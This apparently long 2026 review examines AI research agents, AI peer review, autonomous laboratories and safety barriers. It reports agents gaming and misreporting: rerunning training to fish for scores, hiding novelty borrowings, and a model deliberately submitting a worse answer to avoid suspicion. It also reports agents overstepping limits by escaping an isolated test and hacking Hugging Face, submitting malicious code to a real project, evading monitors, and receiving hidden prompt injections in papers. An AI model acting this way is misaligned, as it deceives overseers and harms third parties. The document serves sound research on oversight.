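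King and Worthington make the strongest case for AI reviewing. They compared Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of 124 papers with 134 human reviews of the same papers, taken from a Harvard service that pays its reviewers well and asks for thorough, constructive comments. The AI reviews were rated better on every criterion and had about a third as many incorrect claims, with no fabricated sources. The main judge was GPT-5.5, but former journal editors, who didn't know which reviews were written by AI, also preferred the AI reviews in a sample.

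This fits with the poor results from text-only auditing, because King and Worthington measured which review was better, not how many known errors each one found. Their reviewers worked from manuscripts, without traces, and a review counted as accurate if its claims matched the manuscript. A review that relied on a manuscript's false description of the data would presumably pass that test. AI may already be better at reading papers, but that may not help a journal find out what an agent did before writing one.

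### When reviewers miss the same errors

A journal that uses several AI reviewers may get less varied criticism than it expects. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms by one measure, compared with 3% for pairs of people. But 26% of the issues AI reviewers raised were ones no human reviewer had mentioned. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore seems more worthwhile than adding a second or third.

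Overlap in what reviewers notice is only indirect evidence about what they miss. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured this more directly by planting errors in astrophysics papers and recording which ones each of six AI reviewing systems found. For different pairs of systems, the correlation ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. If two reviewers each miss a share q of the errors and their results have correlation r, then

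share that both miss = q² + r × q × (1 − q)

Suppose each reviewer misses half the errors. Two independent reviewers would both miss 25% of them. With a correlation of 0.48, they would both miss 37%, and the second reviewer would catch 13 of every 50 errors that the first one missed, instead of 25. A second review is still useful, because the blind spots of today's systems overlap only in part. The 0.48 figure comes from two systems that shared a set of instructions, although one was a single call to a model and the other was an agent with tools. Changing the instructions may therefore be an easy way to get more varied reviews.

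Reviewers can also become more alike without any decision by the journal. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examined 75,800 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference, 21% of which a detector had labelled as AI-generated. Each paper had about four reviews, so if the AI reviews were spread at random, about a fifth of the papers had at least two. The study also generated new AI reviews for 60 of the papers and found that these reviews varied less than human ones. An editor may therefore take agreement between two reviewers as independent confirmation when both pasted the paper into similar models.

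Authors can exploit a weakness that many AI reviewers share. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes hidden instructions to AI reviewers in a preprint and a published paper that the publisher has since retracted.

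## Does the model or its surroundings decide the outcome?

Missing errors would matter less if agents made fewer, but researchers disagree about whether to change the model or its surroundings to achieve this. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute only 1.5% of the explained variation in their agents' success to the scaffold and conclude that developers must change the model. Xin and colleagues set records by building a better environment around an ordinary model and conclude that the environment is now the bottleneck. Neither conclusion follows, because the two studies varied different things and neither measured how surroundings affect the rate of false claims.

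### What the 1.5% figure compares

The 1.5% figure covers only the difference between ReAct and structured tool calls. Ríos-García and colleagues did not compare a hidden grader with an exposed one, or enforced permissions with written instructions. They attribute another 30.1% of the explained variation to "environment–scope", but by "environment" they mean the scientific domain, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the model's surroundings either.

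A share of variance also depends on the range of options in the test. Suppose three models solve 20%, 40% and 60% of some tasks on average, and one scaffold beats another by 4 points whatever the model. The variance between models is (20² + 0² + 20²) / 3 ≈ 267 and the variance between scaffolds is 2² = 4, so the scaffold's share is

4 / (267 + 4) ≈ 1.5%

If we keep the same models but choose two scaffolds that differ by 40 points, the variance between scaffolds is 20² = 400 and the scaffolds' share of the variance rises to 60%. Similarly, the model looks more important when researchers compare very unequal models. Ríos-García and colleagues used versions of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet dated more than a year apart.

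Some scaffolds do make a big difference. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, EvoSCM's procedure for recording and checking predictions raised success by 36 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 49 points for GPT-5.5. Switching from the older model to the newer one added only 5 points without the scaffold and 18 with it. The two models are closely related, so testing a wider range of models might have shown that the choice of model matters more than the scaffold.

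Even simple choices about what a model keeps in its context can affect its score. On ARC, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions from the conversation. According to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), keeping the reasoning and condensing old material instead of deleting it raised the score on the public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

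### What a record leaves out

EurekAgent's records show that an ordinary model can get excellent scores in a well-designed environment. But each record is the best of many graded submissions, and a research paper also contains claims that no grader scores. So we can't infer from the records how often EurekAgent's agents would make false claims in a paper.

A model that scores highly can also cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol set a record of 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, but it sometimes cheats, according to OpenAI's own documentation, cited by Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. Another contest was to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one GPU as quickly as possible. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* ranks Anthropic's Fable model first both for speed and for exploiting loopholes in the task.

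### The same model in seven research agents

*ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, allows a fairer comparison because seven of its agent setups use the same model. Each of its 40 tasks comes from a published paper. The agent receives the question, the raw data and some related literature, but not the paper, and must write a research report. Experts broke each paper's findings into weighted criteria, and GPT-5.1 scored the reports against them. A score of 50 out of 100 means the report is about as good as the original paper.

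| Agent | Model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.5 |
| EvoScientist, newer version | GPT-5.4 | 18.8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 18.4 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 | 16.6 |
| ResearchClaw | GPT-5.4 | 16.3 |
| EvoScientist, older version | GPT-5.4 | 15.5 |
| ARIS, built on Codex | GPT-5.4 | 13.6 |
| Nanobot | GPT-5.4 | 12.8 |
| Plain loop with tools | Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.9 |
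| Plain loop with tools | GPT-5.4 | 15.3 |

Xin and colleagues cited this benchmark as evidence that the general coding agents Claude Code and Codex beat every specialised research system. That claim now needs qualifying, because EvoScientist, a newer specialised system, scored 0.4 points higher than Codex. A gap that small means little with one run per task. Claude Code still leads, but unlike its rivals it used Opus 4.6. That model scored 19.9 even in the plain loop, so Claude Code added only 1.6 points, compared with the 3.1 points Codex added to GPT-5.4.

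The comparison between Codex and ARIS supports Xin and colleagues' doubts about prescribed workflows. ARIS adds to Codex a research procedure in which several agents criticise one another's work, and it scored 4.8 points lower than Codex alone. GPT-5.4 also did better in the plain loop than in either ARIS or Nanobot, so a model can do worse with an elaborate scaffold than with a minimal one.

The benchmark also includes 17 models in the plain loop, with scores from 12.4 to 20.7. Their standard deviation is 2.4 points, compared with 2.2 for the seven setups that share GPT-5.4. On these tasks, the choice of agent made about as much difference as the choice of model. Some of the spread in both groups is due to chance, and the scores don't measure tampering.

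No combination scored close to 50. The agents usually finished their reports, and all seven systems scored above 70 for professionalism on a separate scale. Their main failures were unsuitable experiments, figures or conclusions that did not match the key evidence, and missed central findings. Tasks that were hard for one agent were mostly hard for the others, which suggests a weakness that none of these scaffolds fixed.

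### A training method the agents had not seen

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether agents could develop a new way to train language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the evaluation and compares the agents' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that human researchers published in January 2026.

SDPO lets a model learn from feedback on its own mistakes. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the model writes a program that crashes, then receives the error message. It uses the message to recalculate the probability that it would write each part of the original program. Training moves the model toward these revised probabilities, so it learns which parts to change without writing a second program.

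GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only legitimate changes, the figure fell to 15%. That gain seems to have come from copying known methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

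Both agents made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own. Both write-ups also overstated how new their methods were and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

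Picking the best run can easily make a useless method look like an improvement. If the method's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level.

Both the models and their surroundings contributed to this failure, because the models chose to rerun the training and the environment let them benefit from it. Cutting off the internet kept them from looking up SDPO but didn't prevent repeated runs. Hiding the grader wouldn't have helped either, because every score was genuine. A better environment could retrain the final method several times with new random seeds and report the average, so that earlier lucky runs wouldn't count. Building an environment that makes an agent properly credit earlier work would be much harder.

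Owen and Bye also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any agent, using a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO, although it had searched for the name in the starting code. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several disappointing experiments, and then presented a change that contributed little as its main innovation. Neither model matched the original result. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper, so a lack of ideas wasn't the agents' only problem.

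Models from two companies produced misleading write-ups, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to one model. But Owen and Bye did not test whether different rules in the environment would have made the agents more honest.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

The agents in Epoch AI's test had a score to raise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had authors from those papers grade the answers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables can detect that new data differ from the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, with $3,000 in model credits, GPUs and full access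 to the web.

The experts rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found its experiments bizarre and thought its results reflected choices made after the fact. Viet Nguyen's main objection to the tables paper was that the agent had tried only a few signals from inside the model, without success, and then concluded that no useful signal existed there. Both reviewers found the writing very hard to follow.

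Africa and Nguyen are co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approaches. However, an AI reviewer that saw only the finished text never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. This weakly supports the experts' verdict, since the reviewer might have rejected a good paper too.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty GPU setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. People stepped in only for matters such as credentials, a scaffold bug, a longer deadline and a request for clearer writing. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' scientific judgment was much worse. They started with ambitious hypotheses similar to the experts' own, then dropped them after small tests too weak to be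 informative.

Kirgis and colleagues had noticed this habit in trial runs and tried to correct it through the environment. They told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but let a subagent (a helper the main agent can call) waive the wait if it judged the exploration sufficient. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. A strict timer would have delayed the writing, but the agent might have spent the extra time on more weak tests.

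The agents also made poor use of what the environment offered. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research. They finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. This is good evidence that the model was at fault, because the agents had both accurate criticism and unused resources. A stricter environment might still have helped, for example by rejecting new drafts until the agent had run a stronger experiment.

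Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures. They take this as evidence that OpenClaw didn't cause them. But they changed the model and the scaffold together, so the failures could come from current models generally or from something the runs had in common, such as the instructions and deadlines.

They also found no significant reward hacking in the agents' logs. The agents often abandoned attractive claims when the evidence turned against them, whereas Sol and Fable 5 had tried to take advantage of chance in Epoch AI's test. Perhaps agents cheat more when their task is to raise a number, or perhaps Opus 4.8 is more honest than the other models. To find out, someone would have to give the same models both kinds of task.

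An earlier attempt suggests which failures may fade as models improve. In 2025 a small team tried four machine-learning ideas with six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude Code did the programming and writing. Three of the ideas failed. When training runs timed out, the system replaced a planned search method with a much simpler standard one. In another case, it went on to test a hypothesis even though its baseline scored 95% below established results. The successful idea required analyzing models' answers rather than training models, and Agents4Science accepted the resulting paper. The team kept session logs to help the agents remember earlier decisions, but an agent with a log can still fail to recognize that its baseline is useless. By mid-2026 Opus 4.8 could handle much harder engineering but still had trouble judging what its experiments showed.

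Even these newer results may soon be out of date. The evaluation group METR reported in November that AI systems' research abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### Crossing models with environments

To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to vary the model and the environment separately, and test every combination. They could then divide each result into parts:

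outcome = average + model effect + environment effect + interaction + chance

The interaction is how much more an environment helps some models than others. For example, hiding the grader may make a big difference to a model that tampers with it but none to a model that never does. If the interaction is large, there is no single answer to whether the model or the environment matters more.

A useful version might include four models of different ages from different companies. Each would work with and without barriers, such as a hidden grader, protected score files and automatic reruns of the final method. Without the barriers, the model would get the same rules as written instructions. Each model would also work with and without research aids, such as EvoSCM's record of predictions. Testing all four models with every combination of barriers and aids would require 16 setups.

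The tasks need answers that the experimenters know and the agents can't look up. Published papers work only until newer models train on them, as Owen and Bye found. The experimenters could instead generate datasets with planted effects, or use unpublished findings. Some tasks should contain no effect, because otherwise an agent that always reports a discovery would look more reliable than it is.

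The experimenters should keep three scores for each run:

- **Performance:** how many of the hidden findings the agent recovers, according to an independent grader that it can't reach.
- **False claims:** how many of the claims in its write-up contradict the known answers.
- **Tampering:** how often it tries to interfere with the grader, data or records, and how often it succeeds.

Barriers should reduce successful tampering almost by design, but it is less clear whether they also reduce false claims. If Ríos-García and colleagues are right, false claims will vary a lot between models but little between environments. If surroundings matter as much as Xin and colleagues believe, the same model will make far fewer false claims in some environments than in others.

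Suppose 20% of papers produced without barriers contain a false main claim, compared with 10% of those produced with them. Detecting that difference 80% of the time would take about 200 independent runs with barriers and 200 without. Testing four models this way would take 1,600 runs. The model fees would come to less than $27,200 at EurekAgent's average of less than $17 per mathematical problem, but could reach $4.8 million at the $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for each question. The experiment is affordable for short tasks with clear answers, but very expensive for the open-ended research where agents' judgment has been weakest.

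## Does reliability carry over to laboratories and messy data?

Comparing agents fairly requires tasks with known answers and a quick way to check the agents' work. Laboratory science often has neither. A test can take weeks and use up the sample, and an expert may have to interpret the measurement. Most of the evidence that agents can be reliable comes from mathematics and programming, so it is unclear how much of it applies to chemistry or biology laboratories.

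### Forty-one new materials in 17 days

The A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses robots to make inorganic powders. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues originally reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Two more succeeded after people stepped in.

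The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. For each target, a model trained on published syntheses suggested up to five recipes, and a second model chose the temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged.

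Machine-learning models then estimated which compounds the powder contained, and an automated fit checked the estimate. The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so it compared each sample's pattern with one calculated from the target's predicted structure. If the target made up more than half of the product, the A-Lab stopped work on that target. Otherwise, an algorithm chose a better recipe based on which compounds had formed.

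### Old materials under new names

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the published patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found at least one problem in 35 of the 36 samples that the A-Lab's team had classed as full successes:

| Problem | Samples affected (of 36) |
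|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the measured pattern very badly | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit isn't the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted ordering, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound was already known | 3 |

The most common problem is that the ordered version of a known disordered material can look like an undiscovered compound. This can happen when two metals can occupy the same kind of position in a crystal. In an ordered crystal each metal has its own positions, while in a disordered one the metals are mixed at random. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because its calculations can't represent a position that is part one metal and part another. It can therefore list the ordered version of a material that is known only in its disordered form.

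One example is Mg₃NiO₄, which the A-Lab's team made after regrinding and reheating the sample by hand. The predicted ordered crystal would produce a peak near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern has none there. It fits a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. The spacing of atoms in such a mixture changes roughly in proportion to its composition. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in this sample, so the nickel share is about

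(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 26%

The formula requires 25%, so the powder had the right ingredients in the right proportions, and only the claim about their arrangement was wrong.

X-rays can't always distinguish an ordered structure from a disordered one. Another target contained lead, tin and antimony. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered version has nearly the same pattern as the disordered one, which was already known.

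Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they don't claim their own fits are definitive. But they argue that anyone announcing a new material has to show that known materials can't explain the evidence equally well, whereas the A-Lab had mainly checked for signs of its target.

### What the correction changed

In January 2026 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes out of 57. After analysing the patterns again by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 and called the other four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this new analysis. (These are not the same 36 samples as in the table, which leaves out products that were less than half target.)

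The correction doesn't refute the main criticism. The amended paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered or a partly disordered version of the target, and it acknowledges that many samples contained prominent by-products. By that standard, the A-Lab succeeded 63% of the time, which is still impressive for a robot trying each target for the first time. This is evidence that the A-Lab can make planned compounds, but it doesn't show that the lab can discover unknown ones.

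Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, ask three questions that help describe this kind of failure: whether the laboratory carried out the intended experiment, whether the result changed a belief or the next experiment, and whether the record supports the claim. The A-Lab did well on the first two and badly on the third, so a faster or more precise robot wouldn't have helped. A false identification also ends the search, because the A-Lab stops trying recipes once its software reports success.

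Better analysis software may prevent some of these errors. *Dara* (2025) presents a program that considers several explanations for a diffraction pattern instead of settling on one. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a newer laboratory that uses this program to search for battery materials. The laboratory's agents see both the estimated contents of the sample and how well the explanation fits the pattern, so they have a chance to notice a bad fit. A good fit could still mislead them, as with tin and antimony.

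Agents may also notice a warning and explain it away. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), agents searched a shared database that contained faulty entries. At least ten recorded something odd about the top-ranked material, such as exposed copper atoms or an extremely low density, but took it as the reason for the material's exceptional performance. One agent correctly calculated that the copper atoms had an unbalanced charge of +8, but then balanced it with negative groups that weren't in the file. Repeating the search with other agents wouldn't have exposed the error, because they would have used the same database.

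### When each test takes weeks

Errors like these are harder to correct when tests are slow. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checks cost almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Agents in biomedicine have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback.

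Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate drugs work. A cell test takes three weeks and gives a positive result for 80% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't. After one round, 40 working drugs and 95 useless ones have tested positive, so a positive result is right only 30% of the time. If the laboratory retests the positives, and the errors in each round are independent, the figure rises to 77% after the second round and 96% after the third. By then nine weeks have passed and the laboratory has discarded about half of the drugs that work.

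The errors often aren't independent, either. Running the same cell test again may repeat the same mistake, just as refitting the same X-ray pattern can't distinguish tin from antimony. A different kind of measurement helps more, but it usually needs other equipment and more of the sample.

Computer predictions can reduce the number of physical tests but can't yet replace them. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) note in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* that when researchers design proteins to bind to a target, 60% to more than 80% of the designs that computers rank highest typically fail in the laboratory.

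Zitnik and colleagues envisage scientists choosing the experiments while AI keeps reviewing the hypotheses as results arrive and records which hypothesis led to which result. This would make it easier to see what scientists had learned from a project, though it wouldn't make the individual tests more informative. Zitnik and colleagues also caution that evidence of agents completing the whole cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal.

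### Robin's drug candidate

One of the best-documented examples is Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, used it to look for existing drugs that might treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. People did much of the work:

| Step | Robin | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a goal | Read 151 papers and proposed helping cells in the retina clear away debris | Named the disease |
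| Choosing drugs | Proposed and ranked 30 | Picked the top five to test |
| Designing the test | Suggested a cell test in outline | Replaced the suggested debris with fluorescent beads, which were easier to get |
| Running the test | None | All of it |
| Analysing the data | Counted how many beads the cells took in | Wrote the analysis prompts and checked the results |
| Second round | Proposed more drugs and a genetic follow-up | Tested ten of the drugs and ran the follow-up |

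In the first round, a research compound called Y-27632 increased the cells' uptake of beads. In the second, ripasudil, a drug approved in Japan for glaucoma, increased it more. Ghareeb and colleagues write that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for this disease, but one of the papers Robin found had already shown that Y-27632 helps retinal cells from human donors take in debris.

In the 2025 preprint, Robin's data-analysis agent reported that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, but a human analysis of the same experiment found only a 1.75-fold increase. A later account, *Put the Lab in the Loop*, gives the agent's figure as 1.89-fold. Both analyses found an improvement, but a researcher deciding whether to pursue the drug would want to know which figure was right.

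This is difficult partly because an analyst must decide which signals come from single, living cells and which come from debris or clumps. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that these choices vary between scientists and can affect the conclusion. Robin can therefore run ten separate analyses and combine them, which should reduce the effect of random differences between runs but won't correct a mistake that most of them share.

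The comparison between the two drugs is also uncertain, because the laboratory used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues say a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

The original tests used a standard line of retinal cells. *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026), published in *Nature* in May 2026, reported further validation in cells taken more directly from human tissue, along with a second candidate called KL001. These results give an agent's idea laboratory support, but they don't show that either drug slows the disease. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, which are much slower than any testing of Robin's candidates so far.

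### Why a valid command can cause a spill

People carried out Robin's experiments, so they could notice an instruction that made no sense. In a self-driving laboratory, an agent's commands go to pumps, furnaces and robot arms. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a safety framework for such laboratories and identifies a "syntax-to-safety gap", meaning that a command can be valid code and still be physically unsafe. Least privilege doesn't close this gap, because an agent with permission to use a pump can still overfill a vial.

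Suppose a vial can hold 10 millilitres and the laboratory sets a limit of 9. The vial already contains 7 millilitres of water, and an agent sends a command to add 3 more. This would bring the total to 10, which is over the limit. A check of the code alone would still accept the command, because it names a real vial and an amount the pump can deliver. Catching the error requires knowing how much water is already in the vial.

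*Safe-SDL* would write the limit as a condition on the state of the laboratory. If V is the volume in the vial, the condition is

V − 9 ≤ 0

After the command, V would be 10 and the left side would be 1, so the software rejects the command. Other conditions can cover temperature, pressure, the space a robot arm may enter, or which substances may share a container. The laboratory has to satisfy all the conditions at once.

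Each command goes through six steps before the software considers it finished:

1. The agent submits its request, and the software logs it.
2. The software reserves the vial and reads its current volume. Without the reservation, two agents could each see 7 millilitres, each add 2, and overflow the vial.
3. A simulation of the laboratory, called a digital twin, carries out the command.
4. The software checks the simulated result against every condition.
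5. If the command passes, the pump runs while sensors watch for anything unexpected.
6. The software confirms that the real volume matches the prediction, and releases the vial.

The check has to cover the whole operation, not just its result. If the agent asked to add 3 millilitres and then remove 2, the vial would end at a permissible 8 millilitres but would first reach 10.

A second barrier works while the pump is running. In this example, the controller might limit the flow, in millilitres per minute, to

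flow ≤ 0.5 × (9 − V)

When the vial contains 7 millilitres, the pump can add up to 1 millilitre per minute, and at 8.5 millilitres it can add only 0.25. If the agent requests 2 millilitres per minute at 7 millilitres, the controller reduces the flow to 1, the closest rate allowed. The water approaches the limit more and more slowly without crossing it. But this mathematical guarantee depends on the accuracy of the volume sensor and the pump.

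### How well tested are these barriers?

Much of the evidence in *Safe-SDL* comes from benchmarks in which language models often fail to recognise laboratory hazards. Those failures are a good reason to have barriers, but they don't show how well the barriers in *Safe-SDL* work. *Safe-SDL* also cites existing systems that use similar ideas. In one case, a simulation predicted that adding a catalyst all at once would overheat a reaction. The software rejected the command, and the agent changed its plan to add the catalyst slowly. One success doesn't show how often such a system would miss a danger or block a harmless experiment.

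*Safe-SDL* suggests giving a laboratory more autonomy after it has typically completed hundreds of operations without an incident. That is a sensible start but a weak test for rare accidents. If an accident happens once in every 100 operations, the chance of getting through 300 without one is

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

Three hundred operations without an accident are good evidence that the accident rate is below 1%. But a laboratory that performs 1,000 operations a week could still have several accidents a week.

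Delley and colleagues at Google give a more direct demonstration. Their system, VERID, keeps a digital twin of a robotic workstation and simulates every block of commands before running it. They tested it with dyes and water. In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was only 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulation rejected the move and the agent switched to seven tips. This shows that the check can catch a real mistake and help an agent correct it, though mistakes matter much less with dyed water than with most of what a laboratory handles.

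### What breaks at night

Many failures in working laboratories are mundane. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, describes the A-Lab operating after midnight with nobody in the room. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the robots stop, and they can't always restart themselves. A graduate student gets an alert, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed. Stopping is the safe response, but the laboratory still needs someone available to help.

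Agents can also write instructions that a machine accepts but can't fully carry out. R&D World reports that instructions from a system called AutoLabs loaded successfully for four of five benchmark experiments, but its robot could fully execute only two of the five. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews work up to August 2026 and concludes that self-driving laboratories have proved feasible within limits, but have not yet been shown to work reliably unattended in open-ended conditions.

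### Safe experiments with wrong results

A command can pass every safety check and still produce bad data. In another of VERID's tests, an agent had to dilute dyes repeatedly, halving the concentration each time. The plan passed the simulation's checks, and the robot completed it without damage. But for three of the four dyes, each step reduced the concentration by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. After ten steps at 1.45, a sample that should be 1,024 times weaker than the original would be only about 41 times weaker.

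The agent noticed the discrepancy and suspected poor mixing. A human operator then watched a side-view video and saw that the pipette tips were too close to the bottom of the wells, where dense dye had collected. Some tips were pressed against the plastic, which partly blocked them. After the agent raised the tips and changed the mixing, each step diluted the dye by a factor of 1.92 to 1.99. The simulation had tracked the volume of liquid correctly but didn't model how the dye would settle. The error came to light because the correct answer was already known, and in an experiment on an unknown drug, someone could have mistaken the same error for a discovery.

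*Safe-SDL* describes a similar failure in chemistry. An automated synthesis produced the intended compound along with an unwanted one of exactly the same mass, and the mass spectrometer couldn't tell them apart. The system recorded a success, continued with the next steps and ended up with a complex mixture. The remedy was to add a second measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, which can distinguish molecules of equal mass. Limits on volume or temperature wouldn't have caught the mistake. Such a mistake can also weaken the safety system, because a rule about which substances may share a container works only if the record of what each container holds is correct.

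## Can the environment itself be trusted?

Purely digital environments can have hidden faults, just as laboratories do. Xin and colleagues argue that well-designed environments can stop agents from cheating, but the people who build them make mistakes. A barrier can have a fault, a grader can measure the wrong thing, and a set of rules can omit an unforeseen harm. Agents are also getting better at finding these flaws.

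### Barriers with faults

Lu and Bengio recount that in July 2026, during a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Smaller leaks can also spoil research. EurekAgent hides its grader, but agents still have to send it solutions and receive scores, and those exchanges can leak information. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a test by METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

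Even accurate scores can reveal the answers. Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the grader reports how many the agent got right. The agent can submit a guess, change one answer and submit again. The score rises if the new answer is right and falls if the old one was. After at most 101 submissions, the agent knows every answer without opening a forbidden file or learning anything about the problem. The designer can prevent this by limiting submissions or keeping a second test set for the final score.

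Rare faults, like rare laboratory accidents, are easy to miss in a short trial. Suppose an agent stumbles on a certain fault once in 10,000 runs. A designer who tests the environment 100 times has only a 1% chance of seeing it, but over 10,000 runs the chance that some agent finds it is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

If the next model finds the fault ten times as often, 1,000 runs with it carry the same risk as 10,000 runs with the current model. A clean record with one model is therefore weaker evidence about its successor.

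Monitoring may catch what barriers miss, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions when told to escape weak simulated sandboxes. Agents may also disguise their results. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A supervisor looking only for implausibly good scores would have missed this.

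### A grader that measures the wrong thing

In GPU MODE's *Blackwell NVFP4 Kernel Hackathon*, which ran from November 2025 to February 2026, programmers wrote kernels (programs that run on a GPU) for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and were ranked by how fast their kernels ran. The four problems were matrix calculations using NVFP4, a format that stores each number in four bits. *My Blackwell NVFP4 Kernel Hackathon Journey* (2025) reports a running time of 22.392 microseconds on the first problem.

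Kokoromyti (2026) documented a reward hack in this competition. On a leaderboard like this, that means getting a faster time without doing the calculation faster. Xin and colleagues cite the hack as one of several real incidents that show why agents need a better environment.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a grader runs each program ten times on the same numbers and reports the average time. An honest program takes 20 microseconds per run. Another program does the calculation once, saves the answer, and returns the saved copy in 1 microsecond on each of the other nine runs. Its average is

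(20 + 9 × 1) / 10 = 2.9 microseconds

It looks about seven times as fast, and every answer it returns is correct. Hiding the grader and protecting the score file wouldn't prevent this, nor would they stop agents from exploiting the tolerance in circle packing. The designer could prevent it by changing the numbers before every run, but would first have to think of the trick. Reading the winning code before announcing a record is a useful second check because it can expose tricks that nobody predicted.

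### Harms that no rule mentions

An agent can do harm even when the barriers and the grader both work as designed. Lu and Bengio describe a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access to measure their full hacking abilities against a simulated target. One agent found a real public software project with a name similar to the target's. It submitted malicious code to the project, invented people to support the change, and kept pressing the human maintainer to accept it even after the harmful code was discovered.

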